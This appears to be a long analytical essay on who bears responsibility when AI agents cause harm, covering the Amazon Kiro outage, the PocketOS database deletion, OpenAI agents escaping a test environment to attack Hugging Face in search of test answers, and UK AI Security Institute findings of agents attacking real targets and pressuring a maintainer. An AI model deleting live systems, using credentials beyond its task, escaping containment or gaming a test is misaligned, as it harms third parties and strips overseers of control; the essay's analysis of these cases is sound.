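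Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the relevant comparison, but its public replies gave no error rates. In December 2025, the code review firm CodeRabbit found that AI-written code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human code in a sample of 470 proposed changes, as Nolan (2026) reported in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. This is weak evidence about Kiro, because writing code is different from changing a live system and models have improved since. Kiro's choice to delete and rebuild the environment was not bizarre, since engineers also do this and it can be the cleanest fix, but a careful engineer would first have checked whether anyone was using the environment.

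The premise about Kiro's default settings would be stronger if the engineer had knowingly switched off the requests for authorisation. Amazon did not say whether that happened. The phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that the engineer may not have known how much Kiro could delete. In that case, the "user" who made the error was whoever set up the role, and the engineer using Kiro was less to blame.

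Configuring permissions is also a design decision. Amazon could have given the agent a narrower role instead of letting it inherit the engineer's. It could also have required a second person to approve any deletion in a live system, whatever the user's settings. If the Financial Times is right that changes normally needed a second approval, the agent bypassed a check that Amazon already had. Calling the failure user error leaves out what Amazon could have done differently.

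The Decoder thought the new safeguards seemed to conflict with Amazon's claim that the failure was only user error. The safeguards are some evidence against that claim, but not much. US courts generally do not admit later repairs as proof of negligence, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make them. The kind of repair is still informative, since Amazon changed the rules for everyone when it could have retrained only one engineer.

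Amazon is responsible whether the user or the tool was at fault, because an Amazon employee was using an Amazon tool on an Amazon system. But the explanation affects the reputation of the tool, which Amazon also sells. The user error argument would matter more if a customer's engineer had done the same thing, because it would put the fault on the customer. According to Engadget, Amazon's managers had also set a goal of 80% weekly use of the tool and tracked it closely, so engineers were not entirely free to do the work by hand.

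The engineer is only partly a moral crumple zone. Amazon blamed the human and treated the technology as faultless, which is the pattern Elish described. But the company did not name the engineer or announce a punishment, and the engineer may have had real control over what Kiro could do.

### Later failures at Amazon

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe failures in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that one of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document prepared for a meeting about the failures. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

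Amazon replied that only one of the failures involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Much as in the imagined case of the grid assistant and the tired operator, a person acted on an AI's advice, but here nobody had tampered with the source.

Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept, since the engineer would presumably have acted differently without the advice. The rest of its explanation was better than the one it gave in February, because it placed some of the fault on the design by saying that Amazon's own systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

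Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site, planned to make senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Treadwell also wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements. A sign-off rule can prevent failures only if signers have time to read what they approve. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that some colleagues relied on AI so heavily that they had stopped reviewing the code.

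According to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026), it emerged in August that Amazon had spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project using Anthropic's Claude, and that nobody had noticed the cost for nearly five months. This was a failure of oversight rather than an outage, and no single operator is a plausible culprit.

### Whom people blame in experiments

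Psychologists and economists have studied blame in controlled experiments, which don't rely on a selection of famous accidents. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) gave people short stories about a car that killed a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, controlled the car, and another was supposed to intervene if the first made a mistake. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings, and for the machine they also averaged the ratings of the car and its manufacturer.

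In stories where the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed humans and machines about equally. In a study with 786 participants, blame ratings were about 82 for a machine that swerved wrongly and 86 for a human, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The rating for a machine that had made no mistake was about 19.

In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, so both had made a mistake. Participants blamed the machine less than the human in these stories. In a second study, a machine with a human backup scored about 60 for blame, while the human scored about 70. A machine that made the same mistake while driving alone scored about 76, about 16 points higher than when a human had also failed.

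Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so lower expectations of machines do not explain why the human was blamed more. This difference disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Awad and colleagues reasonably worried that juries would let manufacturers off too lightly, but jurors hear expert witnesses and weeks of argument, while these participants read a few sentences.

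Many headlines blamed the AI, although these results might suggest that people would blame the engineer more, since both arguably made mistakes. One explanation is that deleting a system is more like the wrong swerve than a failure to brake, because Kiro did the damage and the engineer at most failed to prevent it.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people can avoid punishment by handing a decision to someone else. In each group of four students, player A could split 20 points equally, or give nine each to A and B and one each to the other two. In some versions, A could also let B choose. One of the other two players, picked at random, could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others. Points were worth real money, and 920 students took part in seven versions of the game.

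When player A delegated the choice to player B and B chose the unfair split, the disadvantaged players punished mainly B and almost spared A, even though A had gained just as much and could have chosen the fair split. The pattern held when students played ten rounds, so they did not learn to punish A more. Players in A's position delegated three times as often when the others could punish them.

In another version of Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, player A could hand the choice to a computerised die but not to player B. This also shifted some of the blame away from A, but less than delegating to a person did. An AI agent is like the die because punishing it achieves nothing, but like player B because it appears to choose. If the result carries over, an engineer who gives a task to an agent keeps more of the blame than a manager who gives a task to an engineer. When a manager delegates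 to an engineer and the engineer delegates to an agent, blame would tend to move down from the manager and stop at the engineer, the last person anyone can punish. This is a guess, since Bartling and Fischbacher did not test such a chain.

An intermediary can be punished even without the power to make the outcome fair. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reported a version of the game in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair splits. Participants still punished the intermediary more, and the first player less, than when the first player chose an unfair split directly. This comes close to reproducing a moral crumple zone in a laboratory. Participants did not punish the intermediary more when that player only started a random draw.

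Shifting blame can also backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, a spokesperson announced some unfair decisions in place of the person who made them. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily. Amazon may have run a similar risk with its public rebuttals. Quinn's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) mocked the company for publishing two of them in three weeks.

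### When it is fair to blame the person

Blaming the person closest to a failure is fair if they had real control, enough time to use it and enough information to know they should. The engineer Alexey Grigorev probably had all three when he lost a database holding years of course data. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop misled the agent about which system was real, and it deleted the live one. AWS support staff helped restore the data. Grigorev publicly blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and removing the checks that would have prevented the deletion. He seems right, because he could have made the agent ask for permission but chose to let it work alone.

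In other cases one of the three conditions was missing. The Therac-25's technicians lacked information, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had. Spain's grid operators lacked time in the last 24 seconds. The worker at the pumping station had a little time but no authority to depart from the procedure. The Air France pilots are harder to judge. They had control and knew how to recover from a stall, but they had only a few minutes to make sense of contradictory warnings. They deserve some blame, though less than they received in the headlines.

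How much blame the Amazon engineer deserves depends on facts that Amazon has not published. If the engineer knew about the extra permissions and switched off the requests for authorisation, some blame is fair. That would not reduce the blame on whoever let agents inherit those permissions. If the engineer did not know, most of the fault lies with the people who configured the role.

A reviewer who approves changes without reading them can be at fault too, but not if the employer left no time to read them, as may have happened with the banks' patches. Suppose a company sends a reviewer 200 AI-written changes a day and each takes ten minutes to check properly. The reviewer can check 48 in eight hours, so the other 152 must wait or go through unread. If the company penalises delay, it has in effect chosen to have them approved unread.

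*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team behind Kiro uses an agent to investigate alarms in its own service. One Sunday an alarm went off at 2:33 a.m., and by 2:46 the agent had written a diagnosis and recommended next steps. The engineer on call read it, made a decision and typed one sentence. Nearly 97% of the agent's actions only read data, and the team can put controls on the rest, which greatly reduces the risk of another deletion. But the engineer has to rely on evidence that the agent selected, in the middle of the night, while customers are waiting. If the diagnosis is wrong, blaming the engineer would be fair only if they had the time and a practical way to check it.

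## Who is responsible when an AI agent acts against instructions

The argument at Amazon was about which people had given Kiro too much freedom, because nobody reported that it had disobeyed an instruction. Agents can also do things that their developers and operators tried to prevent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, and the company noticed it only after it was over. Some philosophers think it would be unfair to hold any human responsible for harm of this kind.

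### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument for that view is in Matthias's *The responsibility gap*, which appeared in 2004. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict its behaviour.
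3. So they are not responsible for what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

People commonly link responsibility to control. If a car's brakes fail without warning just after a proper service, most people do not blame the driver. Matthias added a claim about prediction, which he supported with the history of programming. The author of an early program wrote out every step, so anyone who read the steps could work out what the machine would do. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody wrote, and an autonomous agent then meets situations that its maker never saw. At each stage the programmer gives up some control. Suppose an agent at the pumping station learned from months of operation that a lower cut-out setting reduces wear. The developer would not find that rule in the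 code.

Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap. Three years later the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He argued that if one committed a war crime, it would be unfair to punish the programmer or the officer who sent it, and pointless to punish the weapon.

Unlike the machines Matthias had in mind, most of today's agents stop learning when their developer releases them. This makes their behavior somewhat easier to predict, since a developer can test the same model thousands of times, but no developer can test every situation.

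### Replies to the argument

A person who cannot control a machine can still decide whether to use it. A tiger's owner does not know when it will bite but chose to keep it, and the common law has long made owners of wild animals pay for the harm the animals do, even without proof of carelessness. Matthias was probably right that society will not give up learning machines, but that does not excuse a company for giving a particular agent access to a particular system when it could easily have refused.

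This reply works better for liability than for blame. A hospital may choose a well-tested machine that saves many patients and injures one. The hospital did nothing wrong, but its choice was a cause of the injury, and there may be good reasons to make the hospital pay.

Another reply is that people can owe duties of care without being able to foresee the exact act. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, made harms that nobody foresaw the central case. A landlord who leaves a staircase dark is at fault even without knowing which tenant will fall or when. Thompson's test for officials who plead ignorance works in the same way. Someone who runs an agent can limit its access, monitor it and stop it when something looks wrong, all without knowing what it will do next. If this is right, the argument's first premise is too strong, because control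 over the risk is enough for responsibility.

Some philosophers deny that a responsibility gap exists. On one version of this view, a machine has no right to act on its own account and only uses freedom that a person lent it, and that person accepted responsibility for the results in advance. Others point out that blameless accidents are not new. Perrow's system accidents also had no culprit, and nobody concluded that nuclear plants had created a responsibility gap.

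These replies do not fully answer Matthias's worry. Suppose careless operators make ten bad switching decisions a year on a grid, and each time somebody is at fault. The grid company then replaces them with a carefully chosen, well-supervised agent that also makes ten bad decisions a year. The harm is the same, but now perhaps nobody is at fault. This matters to people who think victims deserve more than money. But the gap is much smaller than the one Matthias described, because it exists only where everybody took the care they owed. It is also only a gap in fault. The grid company would still have to explain itself to its regulator, and the law could still make it pay.

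### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) was measuring how well its models could hack, using a publicly known set of test problems. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks so that it could measure the most they could do. The agents exploited flaws in the software that restricted their internet access, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

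California later alleged in a complaint that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days. The dates below come from the two companies' disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's on-call staff to investigate the agents' activity. They advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over a server in the test environment. Tests resume two days later. |
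| 11–13 July | Agents break into part of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably involved. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

The accounts differ on who told whom. OpenAI's technical report says that it made the connection and informed Hugging Face, while California's complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* repeated a Reuters report that OpenAI was unaware of the attack until Hugging Face published its disclosure. These accounts could be compatible, since OpenAI's staff may have read the disclosure and then searched their own systems. The order hardly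 matters for deciding fault, because OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until six days after its agents had finished, when Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and published an account of it.

Hugging Face did most of the repair work. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it rebuilt the machines the agents had entered, replaced passwords and access keys, brought in outside specialists and reported the attack to the police. It also advised its users to replace their own keys. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so they had to use an open model on their own computers. The attacking agents had run without such filters. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to its programme for security researchers. Neither company has said what the attack cost.

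### How each party described responsibility

Hugging Face was gentle with OpenAI. It apologised to its users for the disruption and said it had closed the flaws in its own data processing that let the attacker in. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Some of this may be prudence, because the two companies work in the same industry and were investigating together. Delangue's description is also fair, since the worst that anyone has alleged against OpenAI's staff is recklessness about the risk.

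OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had removed the safeguards on purpose and that it needed better containment and monitoring. But the headline was about the two companies partnering to address a security incident, and the statement described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and the incident as unprecedented. A reader could take this to mean that the models were at fault and that nobody could have foreseen the incident. Fortune (2026) reported that within days other AI executives were pressing for more detail, and OpenAI promised a full technical report. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI models, to independently assess the models' behaviour.

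In the technical report, OpenAI went further than in the first statement and conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This amounts to admitting a cause, but the mention of hindsight is there to avoid admitting fault.

Hindsight is a reasonable excuse for missing a faint sign, but a poor one for restarting the tests within two days of 5 July, when staff discovered that agents had taken over a server. L3Harris made much the same mistake when its technician went back to El Dorado. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found, and the agents escaped through a different one that the software's maker did not know about either. But a company that has just seen its agents break through one barrier has good reason to expect them to try others.

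Nobody could have predicted that these agents would choose Hugging Face, or which flaw they would use, so in that sense the prediction premise is true of the attack. But OpenAI could predict that agents trained to hack, with their safeguards off, might try to get out, and it built a closed environment for that reason. Its duty was to keep that environment closed and to watch it. The reply that people can have duties without exact foresight fits this case very well, and leaves little or no gap in responsibility.

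It is harder to say who inside OpenAI was at fault. The on-call staff made the decision of 27 June, and a company could easily have used them as a moral crumple zone, but OpenAI has not named or blamed them. Whether they deserve any blame depends on what they knew, whether they had authority to stop the test, and how often such alerts turned out to be harmless.

### California's lawsuit

Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI in August to demand more information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said that OpenAI had "released" the model that carried out the attack. That is wrong, because the more capable model was for internal use only and GPT-5.6 Sol was running without its public safeguards. The mistake matters a little because releasing a dangerous product and losing control of an experiment are different faults that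 call for different precautions.

California opened its own formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also names a hundred unidentified defendants, a common practice in California that lets a claimant add people or companies later.

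In its complaint, California dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that such tests were strictly controlled. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accused OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, OpenAI was less accountable than its long technical report suggests, because it chose what to explain in the report and did not fully answer the state's questions.

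Bonta said at his press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

The first of the suit's two claims is public nuisance. In California a nuisance is anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and it becomes public when it affects a considerable number of people at once. The state has to show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable and that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in creating it. It may also have to show that OpenAI knew of the danger. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a judgment against three companies over lead paint because they had promoted it for use in homes while knowing that it was harmful. The court did so although the companies did not own the walls or control the paint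 on them, and they eventually settled for $305 million. The complaint probably says that OpenAI acted "knowingly" because of that case.

The state's biggest problem may be proving a considerable number of victims. The attack reached one company's systems and a handful of accounts elsewhere, and Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models its users download. The state argues that the nuisance is the continuing danger and that the attack was only one example of it. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which follows the Guardian's report, points out that the report does not identify the others. A court will want to know how serious they were and whether they are still happening.

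The other claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, is easier to prove. The law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice counts as fraudulent if it was likely to deceive members of the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. CrowdStrike's shareholders did have to prove intent, and their suit failed on that point. The state's case will depend on exactly what OpenAI said about its tests, and on whether a company that let the tests resume after 5 July could honestly describe them as tightly controlled.

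The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and remove the danger, and to impose civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the 80 incidents once, the maximum would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million people who had read a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, although judges have wide discretion to set a lower amount.

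OpenAI answered that the state was singling it out over a problem that all the leading laboratories had recognised, Bot Mutiny reported. It also said it had improved safety since the summer. The improvements could help it, because a court has less reason to order a company to remove a danger it has already removed. The complaint about being singled out is weak in law, since other companies' carelessness does not excuse OpenAI's. It may even help the state, because if every major laboratory had recognised the problem, so had OpenAI, which makes it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

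Four days before the state sued, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A public interest law nonprofit had sued OpenAI alone in September, arguing that the company knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property themselves, a requirement that does not apply to the attorney general. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations to meet in 2023, when it accepted that staff time spent responding to an unlawful practice could count as such a loss.

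In its press release, the state argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. But even if California won everything it asked for, Hugging Face would have to bring its own suit to recover any of its costs, because penalties go to the government and an injunction awards no money.

### The defence that AB 316 removes

If Hugging Face or anyone else did sue in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that the agents had acted on their own. Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the law in October 2025 as California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, its supporters included labour unions, while TechNet, a technology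 industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

The statute is narrower than a full answer to Matthias, because it does not make anyone liable. The claimant still has to prove whatever the claim requires, which in an ordinary negligence case means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The defendant may still offer any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted.

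Suppose an agent lowers pump B's cut-out setting, the station fails and a household sues the water company. Under AB 316, the company cannot argue in its defence that the agent decided to do it. It can still argue that the voltage dip would have stopped the station anyway, that the agent's developer was mostly to blame, or that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would touch a safety setting. That last defence is very close to Matthias's premise about prediction, so AB 316 still allows an argument similar to the one it bars.

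Defendants can probably make only limited use of the argument that an agent's action was unforeseeable. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and seldom whether it could have foreseen the exact sequence of events. A company that gave an agent access to the cut-out settings would struggle to argue that a wrong setting was unforeseeable. The argument would be stronger if no agent had ever shown that type of behaviour, but such cases will become rarer each year because companies now publish accounts of what their agents have done. After July 2026, no AI developer can plausibly say that it did not know agents might break out of a test.

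The defence that others were at fault may matter more in practice. Hugging Face has admitted that flaws in its own systems let the agents in. California reduces an award by the claimant's share of the fault and, unlike Georgia, does not bar a claimant who bears half or more. A jury might well put no fault on Hugging Face, since people do not usually blame the owner of a weak lock for a burglary. But OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault, while it could not shift blame to the agents.

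The statute refers to harm done to "the plaintiff", so it fits private claims better than a suit by the state on behalf of the public. Courts have not yet decided whether it applies to Bonta's case. In any case, OpenAI's public response does not rely on the agents' autonomy.

### The Federal Trade Commission's position

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, took the same position in late September. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, reported his warning that the humans who operate AI systems are accountable, not the tools. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, interpreted Ferguson's refusal to treat agents as independent actors to mean that responsibility will fall on whoever wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence.

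A warning from the FTC chairman is much weaker than a statute. It describes how the agency intends to use its existing powers, and a later chairman could change course. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, and individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

Ferguson dissented in 2024 when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recalls the argument that punishing a developer for what its customers might do with a general tool stretched the agency's authority. The two positions are consistent, because Rytr's customers would have chosen to post the fake reviews, whereas in the Hugging Face attack OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so there was no separate customer to make such a choice.

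Zweifel-Keegan also notes that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far as consumer protection law. The main federal hacking statute generally requires someone to gain access intentionally and without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. Matthias does have a point here, because an employee who had done by hand what the agents did would risk prison, while a prosecutor might find nobody behind the agents who had criminal intent. It is debatable whether that is a defect in the law, since most legal systems reserve their harshest penalties for people who meant to do wrong and leave careless companies to regulators and civil courts.

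### When the tester and the developer are different

OpenAI trained the models, ran the test and built the environment that failed, so the only other party it could blame was the maker of the flawed software. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar failure the same month with models it had not trained.

Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's account of running one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organisations without permission. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that, in the most serious case, an agent tried to insert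 malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute said in October that the agent had also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, and that no harm had resulted.

The institute alone chose to give the agents internet access and switch off the filters against cyber misuse, and both choices helped cause everything that followed. A tester that gives an agent a hacking problem and internet access takes on a duty to monitor where it goes.

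The comparison between models suggests that Anthropic contributed to the bad behaviour. All the models faced the same challenge under the same permissive conditions, yet one accounted for almost all of the bad behaviour. If the institute's setup fully explained it, the actions should have been spread more evenly. The comparison is not conclusive, because a model that had more runs or got further with the problem would also have had more chances to misbehave.

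The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model plainly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, so clearer instructions would probably not have prevented the original attack. The institute is therefore less at fault for leaving this information out, and the company that trained the model to behave this way is more at fault. The institute is still partly at fault for the open connection, because it could have closed it and prevented the attack without changing the model.

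Anthropic frankly called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", but that description leaves open whether the company should have found the tendency before giving the model to others, which bears on its own fault. By the test Thompson applied to officials, the answer depends on what Anthropic's earlier evaluations had shown.

Fault is divided differently in four other incidents, which Anthropic reviewed separately. They took place in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. An agent that attacks a real computer because it was told the computer was simulated has hardly acted against instructions. Most of the fault lies with whoever left the connection open. But Anthropic had chosen the partner and supplied the model, so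 it was responsible for overseeing the partner's work, as the FAA was for L3Harris's. It could have checked the most important claim in its instructions by trying to open a web page from inside the test.

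## Tracing a failure through a chain of people, companies and AI agents

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the institute's open internet connection and Anthropic's model both contributed to the attacks. Comparing several models gave a rough idea of how much each factor mattered. Computer scientists have tried to make such comparisons exact. Their measures are easy to apply to an imaginary pumping station, but applying them to a real failure requires records that the companies involved may have reasons not to keep.

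### From cause to degree of responsibility

Under what lawyers call the but-for test, an act caused the damage if the damage would not have happened without it. The test gives only a yes or no answer, and it goes wrong when two acts were each enough to do the damage. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure that handles both problems. They find the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on a given party. If that number is k, the party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1). A party that was not a cause scores zero.

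The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k, the number of other votes that would have to change first, is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five supporters would have to switch before any one of the remaining votes mattered, so each of the eleven scores 1/6. At 1001–0 each scores 1/501, which quantifies the problem of many hands.

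In the pumping station failure, any one of four changes would have saved the town's water. The controller could have survived the voltage dip, the contractor could have left pump B's cut-out at 50, the water company could have kept two people on the night shift, or the worker could have ignored the procedure and closed the valve. For all four parties k is 0, so each scores 1 and the total is 4. The total can exceed 1 because each score measures how close that party came to being able to prevent the failure alone, not its share of a whole.

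### When several faults were each enough

Suppose again that a second contractor had set pump C's cut-out to 40. A correct setting from one contractor would have saved the station only if the other's had also been correct, so k is 1 and each contractor scores 1/2. The supplier, the water company and the worker still score 1, because each could have prevented the failure alone.

If n parties' contributions are all alike and any m of them would have been enough to cause the failure, then n − m others have to change before one party becomes decisive, and each scores 1/(n − m + 1). With ten contributors, each scores 1 if the failure needed all ten and 1/10 if any one was enough.

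| Contributors the failure needed, out of ten | Other changes required (k) | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 1/5 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 1/10 | 1 |

The Iberian blackout may have been of the middle kind. Suppose 19 Spanish power plants absorbed too little reactive power, and that proper behaviour by any four of them, but no fewer, would have saved the grid. No plant's compliance alone would then have prevented the blackout, so the but-for test would clear all 19. Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility would give each plant a score of 1/4. The figure of four is only an assumption, and finding the real one would require a simulation.

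Timing can matter as much as numbers. In an example that Chockler and Halpern borrow, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Suzy scores 1/2, because the breakage would have depended on her throw if Billy had not thrown. Billy scores 0, although his throw was just as accurate. The same could apply to the two contractors. If pump B stopped a second before pump C, C was already facing the full 90 units and would have stopped at any setting. That one-second gap would reduce the second contractor's score from 1/2 to 0, and proving it would require an accurate log.

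The scores also depend on how the analyst describes the events. If the description leaves out which rock arrived first, Billy becomes a cause too. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this as a strength, since people can then argue about which description fits the world better. That is reasonable, but a party can win the argument by leaving something out. Halpern points out that nobody can conclude that smoking caused a cancer from a model that omits smoking. Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage had a similar gap, because it treated the engineer's permissions as something that could have been different but Kiro's decision as fixed.

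### Shares, blame and fault

A court that divides the cost of a failure among several parties needs shares that add up to 100%. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) calculates such shares with the Shapley value, a method for dividing the proceeds of joint work. The analyst imagines the parties correcting their conduct one after another, in every possible order. Each party's share is the fraction of those orders in which its correction is the one that prevents the failure.

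*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* compares the two measures on a case with three parties, in which parties 1 and 3 together, or 2 and 3 together, could have changed the outcome. All three score 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, even though the outcome could not have been changed without party 3. The standard Shapley calculation gives 2/3 to party 3 and 1/6 to each of the others, which seems a better description.

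But the Shapley value also loses information, because it can give the same scores in two different cases. If any one of four parties in a chain could have stopped the failure alone, whoever corrects first prevents it, so each gets 1/4. If each of the four parties' faults was enough to cause the failure, whoever corrects last prevents it, and each again gets 1/4. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each party 1 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. The difference may not matter to a court dividing the costs, but it matters to an engineer deciding whose precautions would have worked.

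Neither measure accounts for what the parties knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, the degree of responsibility a party should have expected given its information. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what a doctor should have known about a drug than what the doctor knew.

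Even this score differs from fault in the ordinary sense because, as Chockler and Halpern say, their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. The worker at the pumping station scores 1, the same as the contractor who left the wrong setting, though only the contractor was careless. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. The match can only be rough, because people in Oexl's experiment punished an intermediary who had no power to make the outcome fair.

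### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database. Four companies had a part in the failure. PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, which was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud provider.

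PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the failure in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. To do so it needed a token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

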